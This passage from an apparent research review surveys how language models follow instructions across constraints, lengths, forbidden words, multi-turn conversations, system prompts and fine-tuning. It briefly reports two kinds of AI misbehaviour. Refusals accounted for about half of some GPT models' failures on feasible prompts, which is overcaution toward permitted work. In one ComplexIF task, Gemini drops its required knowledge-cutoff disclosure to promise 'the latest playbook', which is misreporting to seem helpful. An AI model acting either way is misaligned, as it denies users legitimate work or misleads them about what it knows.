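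In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 conversations from each of three sources. People wrote both sides of the conversations in two sources, and ChatGPT wrote the responses in the third. Training greatly improved the dialogue scores of Pythia, a family of base models. The average score GPT-4 gave the 6.9-billion-parameter version for recognising what the user wanted rose from 1.75 to 7.56. Average scores on general benchmarks fell slightly.

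Chen and colleagues tested each model on conversations from its own training source, so the results don't show which source is best. GPT-4's four ratings, for qualities such as taking turns and understanding references, also correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.99, so they may measure general quality rather than four separate skills.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the value of training on multi-turn conversations depends on the base model. They compared their full set of single-turn human requests with a set of multi-turn Magpie conversations. After training on the single-turn data, OLMo 2 13B scored higher in the first turn of MT-Bench (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower in the second (5.39 against 6.50). Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher in both turns with the single-turn data, with 6.47 against 4.82 in the second.

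The two sets differed in size, in who wrote the requests and in which model wrote the responses, so the number of turns may not explain the difference in results. A developer could test the effect of the number of turns by training one copy of a model on full conversations and another on single exchanges taken from them, with the same number of response tokens in each.

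## Which single requests models fail to follow

Models fail to follow some kinds of instruction far more often than others, even when the whole request is in one message. For example, a model that reliably writes in a friendly tone may still write the wrong number of sentences.

### Many constraints at once

A shop might want a product description that meets five constraints, including exactly nine sentences, three paragraphs and no digits. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With ten such constraints, it meets them all about 35% of the time.

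In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) compared real models with this arithmetic. Vasileva asked 15 models for a short text with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check, and removed combinations that no text could satisfy.

| Model | Constraints met (%), 1 in prompt | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | Number at which it met them all less than half the time |
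|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 92.9 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3 | 77.1 | 70.1 | 50.2 | 23.5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 54.6 | 49.1 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |

The data differ from the simple arithmetic in two ways. First, the chance of meeting each constraint falls as more are added. Averaged over all the models, it was about 72% with one constraint and 41% with eight, a relative drop of roughly a twelfth per added constraint.

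Second, models meet every constraint in a prompt more often than they would if failures were independent. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them, which would give a 40% chance of meeting all six under independence, but it met all six at least half the time. Some prompts contain easier constraints than others, and some failures occur together. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences can break both a sentence limit and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. Most pairs of constraints have little in common, though, and the average correlation between their failures was only 0.067, where 1 would mean they always fail together.

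Compliance fell most for constraints that a model has to keep track of throughout the text. The models always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so only 54% of the time across all prompts. They included the required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 80% of the time across all prompts.

The results probably understate what these models can do. Reasoning can use up the output limit before the model finishes its answer, and Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on feasible prompts were refusals. Many of the constraints are also odd, such as a series of sentence lengths that reads the same forwards and backwards.

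Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and revise its answer raised the share of fully correct responses by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. Making five attempts and using a program to find a correct one helped more, with maximum gains of 22 to 24 points on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. If the attempts were independent, a 30% chance of success would rise to 83%, a gain of 53 points. The real gain is smaller because models tend to repeat their mistakes.

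In the IFBench experiments, training made models follow individual constraints more reliably but also made their responses worse. GPT-5.5 was the newest OpenAI model in Vasileva's study, so its results don't show how many constraints GPT-6 models can handle.

### Constraints on one part of a document

Business prompts often set different rules for different parts of the output. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) examined 1,232 prompt templates from software projects on GitHub. About half specified a format, and two-thirds of those placed at least one requirement inside another.

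The benchmark has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths of nesting. One prompt asks for a news brief as a JSON object with a headline and a list of bullets. The headline must include the words "report" and "policy" and be at most 60 characters long, and the list must have three items of at most 15 words each. A program finds each part and checks it separately. The table shows the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint.

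| Model (%) | No nesting | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Four other models | 48.7–63.3 | 3.3–10.0 | 2.0 | 1.3–4.0 |

Every model did much worse with a single level of nesting. Mao and Chen suggest this is partly because instruction-tuning data mostly contains flat lists of constraints. The scoring also lowers the results, because if the program can't find a section, every constraint inside it fails. GPT-5.5 passed 82% to 98% of the time on the five hardest types of constraint, but its constraint-level pass rate over the whole benchmark was 65.3%, so many of its failures were probably in the structure rather than the text.

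Nesting depth may matter less than the table suggests. GPT-5.5's constraint-level rate fell from 95.2% to 59.8% with the first level of nesting, but was 66.9% with three levels. The later decline in its task-level rate is probably due to more constraints in each prompt. Its high average on LIFT-Bench's outlined documents also suggests that it can follow separate rules for separate sections.

More reasoning may help, but the study doesn't establish this. The two leading models ran with high reasoning effort, and Mao and Chen attribute their lead to working through the constraints before answering. But they didn't run the same models with less reasoning, and they ran two of the weaker models in compressed form. They also didn't test retries, fine-tuning, or software that forces the output into a valid format, though such software might prevent some of the structural failures.

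### Tone is easy and layout depends on the model

Purpura and colleagues asked seven models to write marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and staff memos, with up to 20 of 21 possible constraints. The table shows how often five of the models followed each of six constraints.

| Constraint (% met) | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
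| Keep to the given tone | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Avoid contradictions | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Arrange the body in lists, using only dashes | 99 | 66 | 42 | 34 | 7 |
| Keep paragraphs short | 88 | 82 | 64 | 62 | 87 |
| Score 70–80 on a readability formula | 81 | 60 | 54 | 68 | 42 |
| Avoid unsupported superlatives | 69 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 66 |

The near-perfect scores for tone and coherence may overstate how well models follow those requests, because GPT-4o-mini graded them from 1 to 10 and half marks counted as a pass. A model would also normally write a coherent email without being told to. The gap between 99% and 7% on dashed lists is more reliable because programs checked the layout rules.

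Part of the difficulty comes from conflicts between constraints. Most models had more trouble reaching the readability target when they also had to use certain keywords, which were often long. The order of the constraints also mattered. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were better at following constraints near the beginning of the list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral were better with later ones, so moving an important rule to the top could help with some models and hurt with others.

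A model's habits probably explain many of the other failures. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models met over 99% of constraints that matched how they normally write programs. Compliance was 9.3 points lower for constraints that went against those habits, and writing the constraints in a different format didn't close the gap.

Purpura and colleagues ran their tests in November 2025 and didn't include retries or fine-tuning. A developer may not need either to fix layout, because ordinary code can turn one kind of bullet into another.

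### Exact lengths and long documents

The strongest models are now good at writing to short, exact lengths. In IFHierBench, GPT-5.5 met 97% of word-count constraints and 90% of character-count constraints. The four weakest models met 37% to 49% of word-count constraints and 24% to 32% of character-count constraints.

Models generate tokens, so they have no direct count of words or characters. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to estimate the length of their own text. Their errors grew as the text got longer, and the Qwen models that estimated length better also controlled it better.

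Recent models still have trouble keeping longer documents within a word limit. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to write military planning briefs of no more than 3,000 words. The models wrote at least 480 briefs, but only 285 stayed below the limit. The task encourages length, because longer briefs tended to get higher scores when there was no limit.

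Older models, by contrast, wrote far less than requested. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked each model five times for a story in 100 sections, about 20,000 words in total. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176, with almost no variation between runs, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model is following the instruction.

Training a model to write longer outputs doesn't teach it to match a requested length. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that LongWriter-Zero, a model trained for long outputs, wrote a median of 10,990 words when asked for 2,000 to 3,000, and 10,863 when asked for 8,000 to 12,000. In a typical story, 58% of the lines repeated earlier ones word for word.

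Training on length itself works better. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the requested number of words c and the actual number L:

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|L-c|}{c}\right)$$

A 120-word response to a request for 100 words earns 0.8. The full method also trains the model to count the words in its own responses. The table shows results for two of the four small models trained. The length score comes from LIFEBench, a test of length instructions.

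| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: length score | Qwen2.5 7B: IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B: length score | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 80.6 | 43.9 | 85.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1 | 77.1 | 42.6 | 76.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.9 | 79.7 | 67.4 | 73.4 |
| Reinforcement learning and counting | 80.6 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 81.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made length control worse, even though the training examples had the right lengths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long examples dominate the loss, and that a model shown only good examples doesn't learn where the limit is. Learning to count improved the results when combined with reinforcement learning, but had almost no effect without it. But the full method lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 82.5% to 74.5%.

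Other remedies need no training. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) reports that asking for a specific, fairly low word count controls length better than asking for a minimum or a number of paragraphs. He et al. changed token probabilities during generation to prevent common failures, such as skipping sections. This increased the average length of one model's output by 148% and reduced the variation between runs by 69%.

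### Instructions not to mention something

A bank might tell its assistant never to name a competitor. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found that the success of such an instruction depends heavily on how likely the model was to use the word anyway. The study gave Qwen2.5 7B 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. If P₀ is the probability of the word without the instruction, the chance of a violation is roughly

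$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

where σ is the same function as in the reward model. In the experiment, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more.

Naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it, but this popular explanation accounts for only some of the failures. The instruction made the word more likely in 27% of failures, but also in 13% of successes. More often, failures occurred because the instruction had too little effect in the last few layers of the network, where the model selects its next word.

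The test is harder than most writing tasks because it forbids the only natural answer, whereas a model writing a paragraph can usually choose another word. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 87% of the time when there were at least eight constraints. They avoided a forbidden letter only 47% of the time, even when that was the only constraint.

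Rana recommends describing what to avoid without naming it, but didn't test this. The study of code generation found that models seem to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", which suggests asking for an alternative to Y. However, the study didn't test the same requirement worded both ways.

A program can easily search for a forbidden name and request a new response. A developer who controls generation can also block the name's tokens. Neither approach would stop the bank's assistant from writing "the other big bank on the high street". *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares token blocking with two other methods using the party game Taboo, but Rana tested only one small model from 2024 and didn't try fine-tuning.

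### Harmless constraints that spoil the answer

Extra instructions can also make a model get the task wrong, even when it follows them. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with problems a model had already solved. They took five constraints from its correct answer, added them to the problem and had the model solve it again. For example, if the model had solved a problem with two linear equations, an added constraint might be to use two linear equations.

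Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, again solved 96.7% of the mathematics problems, 92.6% of the programming tasks and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8% of its programming tasks the second time, although it passed 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval.

Rewording explains part of the loss. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the mathematics problems without adding constraints, six models solved 92.6% to 97.9% of them again. With the constraints, the same models solved 86.5% to 91.3%. The constraints themselves therefore lowered each model's share of solved problems by three to eight percentage points. Qi and colleagues made no such comparison for programming, where the losses were largest.

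In 50 failures the team read, some answers contained faulty reasoning, while others had the right solution in the wrong form, such as a number without its unit. The network's attention weights on the constraints were also higher in failed responses, which could be a cause or a symptom of the failure.

The team tried three changes to the prompt, but none solved the problem: putting the constraints first, telling the model to prioritize a correct answer, and telling it to think before writing an answer that met the constraints. The last change reduced GLM-Z1 32B's score from 89.9% to 77.9%. Among models built on Qwen2.5, those trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics seemed to cope better than those fine-tuned on long worked solutions, but the two groups also differed in their training data.

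Qi and colleagues tested no model released after 2025. They also didn't try having the model solve the problem first and then apply the constraints in a second request.

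## Do instructions hold over a conversation?

A model that handles a complete request well may do much worse when a user spreads the same request over several messages. One possible cause is that the information arrives in pieces, so the model must either answer early or wait for the rest. The number of constraints can also grow until the model fails to meet them all at once. The model may also rely on its own earlier replies, including the wrong ones. These causes usually occur together in real conversations, so the most useful experiments change one and keep the others fixed.

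### Splitting one instruction into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into "shards" that each hold one piece of information. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours instead of the correct five.

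The team used GPT-4o to draft the shards, then checked and edited them. The instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations.

In four of the tasks, GPT-4o mini plays the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation and rewording it. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal, so the assistant often gets several attempts. The assistant isn't told that more information is coming. Errors by the simulator and the scoring software spoiled only about 2% of the conversations that the team inspected, but the studies of UserLM showed that prompted simulators don't write much like real users.

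| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concatenated | All the shards as a list in one message |
| Sharded | One shard per message |
| Recap | The sharded conversation, then a final message that repeats every shard |
| Snowball | One new shard per message, along with all the earlier ones |

Across 15 models, concatenated scores averaged 95% of full scores, while sharded scores averaged 61%. Most of the drop in sharded scores therefore comes from spreading the information over several messages rather than from rewording it.

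The paper gives two different figures for this loss. In the introduction, average performance falls from 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. In the abstract, the average drop is 39%, which is the relative loss averaged over the models and tasks. Scores in the results table average about 66 for full instructions and 40 for sharded ones. These averages fit the 39% drop but not the fall from 90% to 65%, so 39% is the better summary of the experiment.

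GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested, lost ground on every task:

| Task (score out of 100) | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

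Having several turns isn't enough to cause the problem. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o a ten-sentence document to translate, two sentences at a time, it did no worse than when it got the whole document at once. It could translate each pair of sentences without changing the rest, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the entire answer. The team didn't test creative writing, where a new detail might change a whole story or only one paragraph.

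### Aptitude and unreliability

An average score doesn't distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that does it only some of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore ran every instruction ten times in each condition and calculated two further measures from the set of scores S:

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles, so aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Suppose two models both average 60% on ten pass-or-fail tasks. If one always solves the same six tasks, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If the other solves each task in six runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

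Moving from full to sharded instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability. In sharded conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. The models could often complete the task but did so unpredictably. On pass-or-fail tasks, though, two or three successes in ten runs are enough for full aptitude, so the success rate can fall sharply while aptitude falls only slightly.

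Making sampling less random didn't fix this. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model almost always choose its most probable token. With full instructions, this cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, its unreliability was still about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A single different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

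The team split 31 instructions into two to eight shards and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became much less reliable with two shards, and further splitting made surprisingly little difference.

Answering too early seems to be part of the explanation. In the Python and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This correlation may not be causal, because some instructions may invite both early answers and mistakes. Models may also have added to old code instead of rewriting it, since correct Python programs were 27% longer after a sharded conversation than after a full instruction. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

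### Newer models and models that search

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, running each instruction once at temperature zero. Every model still lost ground:

| Model | Loss from full to sharded (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.4 |

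GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment and 19 in this one, so much of the apparent improvement between the studies comes from differences in method. Within this study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about six points less than GPT-4o, a real but modest gain.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) added document search. They split 750 multi-fact questions across several messages and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, with seven search methods. When the search used all of the user's messages so far, splitting the question lowered scores by an average of 11.7%, measured by word overlap with a reference answer. When the search used only the latest message, the loss was 16.3%. Even when the search used all the messages, splitting raised unreliability by 47%, but it lowered aptitude by only 1.9 points.

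Averaged over the seven search methods, the concatenated condition here shows instead that rewording the question accounted for the entire loss, because it changed which documents the search found. A keyword search lost 11.7 points to rewording, then regained 5.2 when the pieces arrived separately, since each message triggered another search. These extra searches hide a weakness in the models. When the full and sharded versions had both found every document needed, the sharded answers still scored 11.6 points lower.

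The models also differed in how many points they lost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. A developer can't predict the size of the loss from how well a model answers complete questions.

### When constraints pile up

A sharded instruction is complete only at the end. In many conversations, however, the user states a clear rule early and expects the model to keep following it as they add others. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF to test this. Each of its 1,245 verifiable tasks has four to ten user messages and one to three constraints from IFBench. The opening message states the first constraint, later messages add any others, and programs check only the final reply.

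Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every constraint on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The tasks are hard even with a single constraint:

| Model | All met (%), 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | 3, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 5.8 |
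| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 |

With three constraints, most models' pass rates fell to about a third of their one-constraint rates. As in Vasileva's tests, the fall would have been steeper if failures were independent. Xu and colleagues think failures cluster in the same tasks because some topics make every constraint difficult, and that this explains the smaller fall.

Their task selection probably contributes too. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could meet all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This removes impossible combinations, but also many that are possible but very hard. Three constraints are more likely to clash than one, so the remaining three-constraint tasks are easier than random combinations would be. This may also be why the share of individual constraints met didn't fall as the number of constraints grew, although it did fall in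 Vasileva's tests of single prompts.

One failure shows that a model can retain a rule and still break it. A user asks for a poem, then in the third message asks for the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6's final version of the poem follows this rule until one sentence ends with "sea" and the next begins with "Sea-light". Reasoning before answering probably helps catch such slips. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, but also made its outputs much longer.

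### Ten turns and fifty turns

Xu and colleagues found that conversation length had no detectable effect on the pass rate between four and ten turns. The rate rose by 0.53 points per extra turn (standard error 0.46), so it is unlikely to fall by more than about two points over that range. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the latest one.

*SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models became less accurate at following constraints, taken from real users' chats, over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% between the first and last turns when there was a single constraint or when new constraints replaced old ones at regular intervals. It fell by 27% on average when constraints were added or replaced at random points. Accuracy dropped noticeably each time a constraint was added to the existing ones, and models did worse when constraints accumulated than when they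 received them all at once.

These results are compatible. If a 12% loss were spread evenly over 50 turns, only about 1.5% would occur between the fourth and tenth turns, which is too little for ComplexIF to detect. Both studies also find that adding constraints does more damage than adding turns.

Differences in design could explain the rest. *SEQUOR* scores every reply, so a model has to continue from its own earlier replies. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote all the earlier replies in advance, and in the poem example those replies followed the rules. The model under test therefore continues from good examples instead of its own mistakes. Task selection could also hide an effect of length. If long conversations made the constraints harder to meet, more of the long tasks would have failed the eight-attempt test and dropped out.

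### The model's own earlier replies

Comparing the concatenated and recap conditions used by Laban and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much an earlier conversation can hurt performance. The last message contains every shard in both conditions, but in the recap condition it follows the whole sharded conversation. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
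|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower after the sharded conversation than in a fresh one, even though the last message contained the same information in both. GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower.

Li and colleagues tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer by editing finished conversations. They replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is about a seventh of the average loss from sharding in the same study. In a smaller set of conversations, replacing the replies with filler of the same length worked just as well,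 so the gain doesn't come simply from a shorter prompt.

The small average combines large gains and large losses. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 for calls to software tools. It lowered them by 0.133 for Python functions, probably because the old code was often worth building on. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. On pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

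To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which sharding had clearly lowered the score, replaced one reply at a time and let the model regenerate everything after it. At least one edit helped in 63.7% of these conversations. Of the individual edits, 31.5% helped, 10.8% hurt and the rest changed nothing. How close a reply was to the end had almost no bearing on whether replacing it helped, so the harmful replies can't be found with a simple rule such as "delete the oldest replies".

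The 63.7% probably overstates the influence of single replies, because each conversation had about six edits and regenerating a bad answer sometimes improves it even without an edit. If each attempt had a 10% chance of helping, at least one of six would help in 47% of conversations. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with Qwen3 14B by regenerating the later replies without any edit. Editing a single reply still scored 0.085 higher than this control, so single replies do have an effect.

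Real conversations are less demanding than sharded ones. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each message in 350 chats between people and assistants while seeing different parts of the history. GPT-5 judged the answers. For three of the four models, replacing the assistant's replies with one-sentence summaries gave about the same quality as the full history, or better, and so did keeping only the latest exchange. Removing all the assistant's replies lowered quality somewhat, and removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it a lot.

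One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Another is that old replies can introduce errors. In one chat, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that suited only the first. An LLM judge found this kind of carry-over in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies and in 39.3% of conversations.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, and none of the 96 flagged cases they retested was flagged again. They conclude that the content of the replies causes the problem, not the length of the history. This is plausible, but the test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge can hardly identify an error as carried over from an earlier reply once that reply has been removed.

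### Standing instructions from the developer

A developer writes the system prompt once, but it is supposed to apply to the whole conversation. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested a small Qwen2.5 model with a system prompt to answer only in French, while the user asked in English for a story, one chapter per turn. Only 78% of the conversations stayed in French for all eight turns. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt raised this to between 84% and 91%, but with 32 conversations per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

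Users' messages can also conflict with the standing instruction. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models followed system instructions less often in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges, and least often when the user had contradicted those instructions twice. The suggested explanation is that the conversation history fills up with replies in the format the user wanted, and the model continues the pattern.

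A model can also break a system instruction when following it would make the reply seem less helpful. In one ComplexIF task, the system prompt limits the model's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and requires it to say so if asked about later ones. In the fifth message, the user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps its assigned playful tone but offers "the absolute latest playbook" instead of stating the limit. This rule applies only when the user asks a particular kind of question, and models also had trouble with conditional requirements in the study of underspecified prompts.

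### Restating, trimming and training

The simplest remedy for a user is to start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to gather everything said so far into one instruction, then pasting that into the new conversation. Their scores for concatenated instructions suggest that this would recover nearly all of the loss if the summary is complete.

A developer can also repeat the information automatically, but this works less well while the old replies remain. Repeating every earlier shard in each message recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o mini's. A single recap at the end recovered about half, but software can't predict which message will be the last. In document search, Handa and Azad found that repetition could recover the whole loss for three search methods, all of which use a model to extract names or keywords from the question before searching. For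 the other methods, it recovered only part of the loss.

Developers can easily repeat standing instructions because they already have the text. *DIAL* compares giving an instruction once with restating it in every turn of a ten-turn conversation. Its method, which trains a model to follow instructions with adjustable strength, held up best when the instruction appeared only once. When the instruction appeared in every turn, combining that method with an ordinary prompt worked best.

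Deleting all of the model's earlier replies hurt Python tasks but helped with tool calls, so trimming the history needs care. Summaries are a safer default for ordinary chat. Huang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict, for each message, whether the model needs its earlier replies. This kept over 99% of full-history performance with 87% of the tokens, a modest saving.

Training addresses the cause more directly. A developer can't make users state everything at once, and no system prompt can supply a fact that the user hasn't mentioned yet. The model has to learn to wait for the missing details, or to drop its early guesses when they arrive. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on sharded conversations, where the target for the final answer is the one the same model gave when it had the complete instruction. Supervised examples teach it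 not to answer before the instruction is complete. This largely closed the gap between sharded and complete instructions for five models and also helped on two tasks outside the training data, although the tests had only about 100 instructions per task.

Adding one to four unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples for *DIAL* kept its score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout a ten-turn conversation, while the original version's score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn. Ordinary single-turn training data may therefore be part of the reason that models follow instructions less well as a conversation goes on. However, in *Found in Conversation*, training for conversation made Llama 3.2 3B less accurate when it received all the shards at once.

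## What fine-tuning for one task damages

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the loss is usually partial. Training Llama 3.2 3B for conversation had this effect.

A model uses the same weights for every task, so a change that improves its refund replies can also affect how it translates or keeps to a word limit. The loss covers only the training examples, so training does nothing to correct harm elsewhere. One training step moves the weights by −η∇L_task, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇L_task is the direction in which the loss on the training task rises fastest. To a first approximation, the loss on another task changes by

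$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{other}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}$$

Fine-tuning on one task also lowers the loss on another if both benefit from the same change to the weights. If the tasks need opposite changes, the loss on the other task rises, and larger update steps raise it more.

This suggests several remedies:

- **Mix in general data**, so that the loss also covers other tasks.
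- **Use low-rank adapters**, which restrict how the weights can change.
- **Add a penalty for moving away from the original model**, in its weights or in its outputs.
- **Use reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs**, which mostly adjusts the probability of text the model could already write.

### Forgotten skills and weaker instruction following

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. They downloaded eight mathematics models and eight coding models, and trained the other three to estimate a meal's nutrients from an English description.

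| Fine-tuned for | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | Meeting constraints while solving a problem | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a message isn't about food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

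Scores on general skills fell by 33.2 points on average. Much of that drop came from the two nutrition tests, and scores on the other nine tests fell by about 24 points. The mathematics and coding models probably had far more training than a developer would use to change the tone of support replies, so lighter fine-tuning may do less harm.

Tests that combine a task with a constraint are the most useful for a developer. The mathematics models solved 65.0% of those problems, up from 40.6%, so a test of mathematics alone would have shown a clear success. But one correct answer contained a capital R when the prompt required lowercase.

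Losses can also vary widely between subjects. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), training Llama 3 8B on LIMO, a set of worked mathematics solutions, lowered its performance by 12.0% on engineering questions, 3.7% on law and 0.1% on business. A developer who tested only business questions would have missed the damage.

### How much the remedies preserve

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on small models. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on two tasks: learning facts about invented authors and following instructions in Galician. An LLM judge compared the quality of each model's Galician with the original model's. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the changes are in percentage points.

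| Method | New facts: accuracy (%) | IFEval | MMLU | Galician: win rate (%) | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.4 | −19.6 | 89.0 | −25.1 | −10.4 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | +3.1 | −3.2 | 77.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5 | −1.9 | −14.3 | 92.0 | −39.2 | −11.2 |
| Low-rank adapters | 82.3 | −9.1 | −9.2 | 90.5 | −45.6 | −2.1 |
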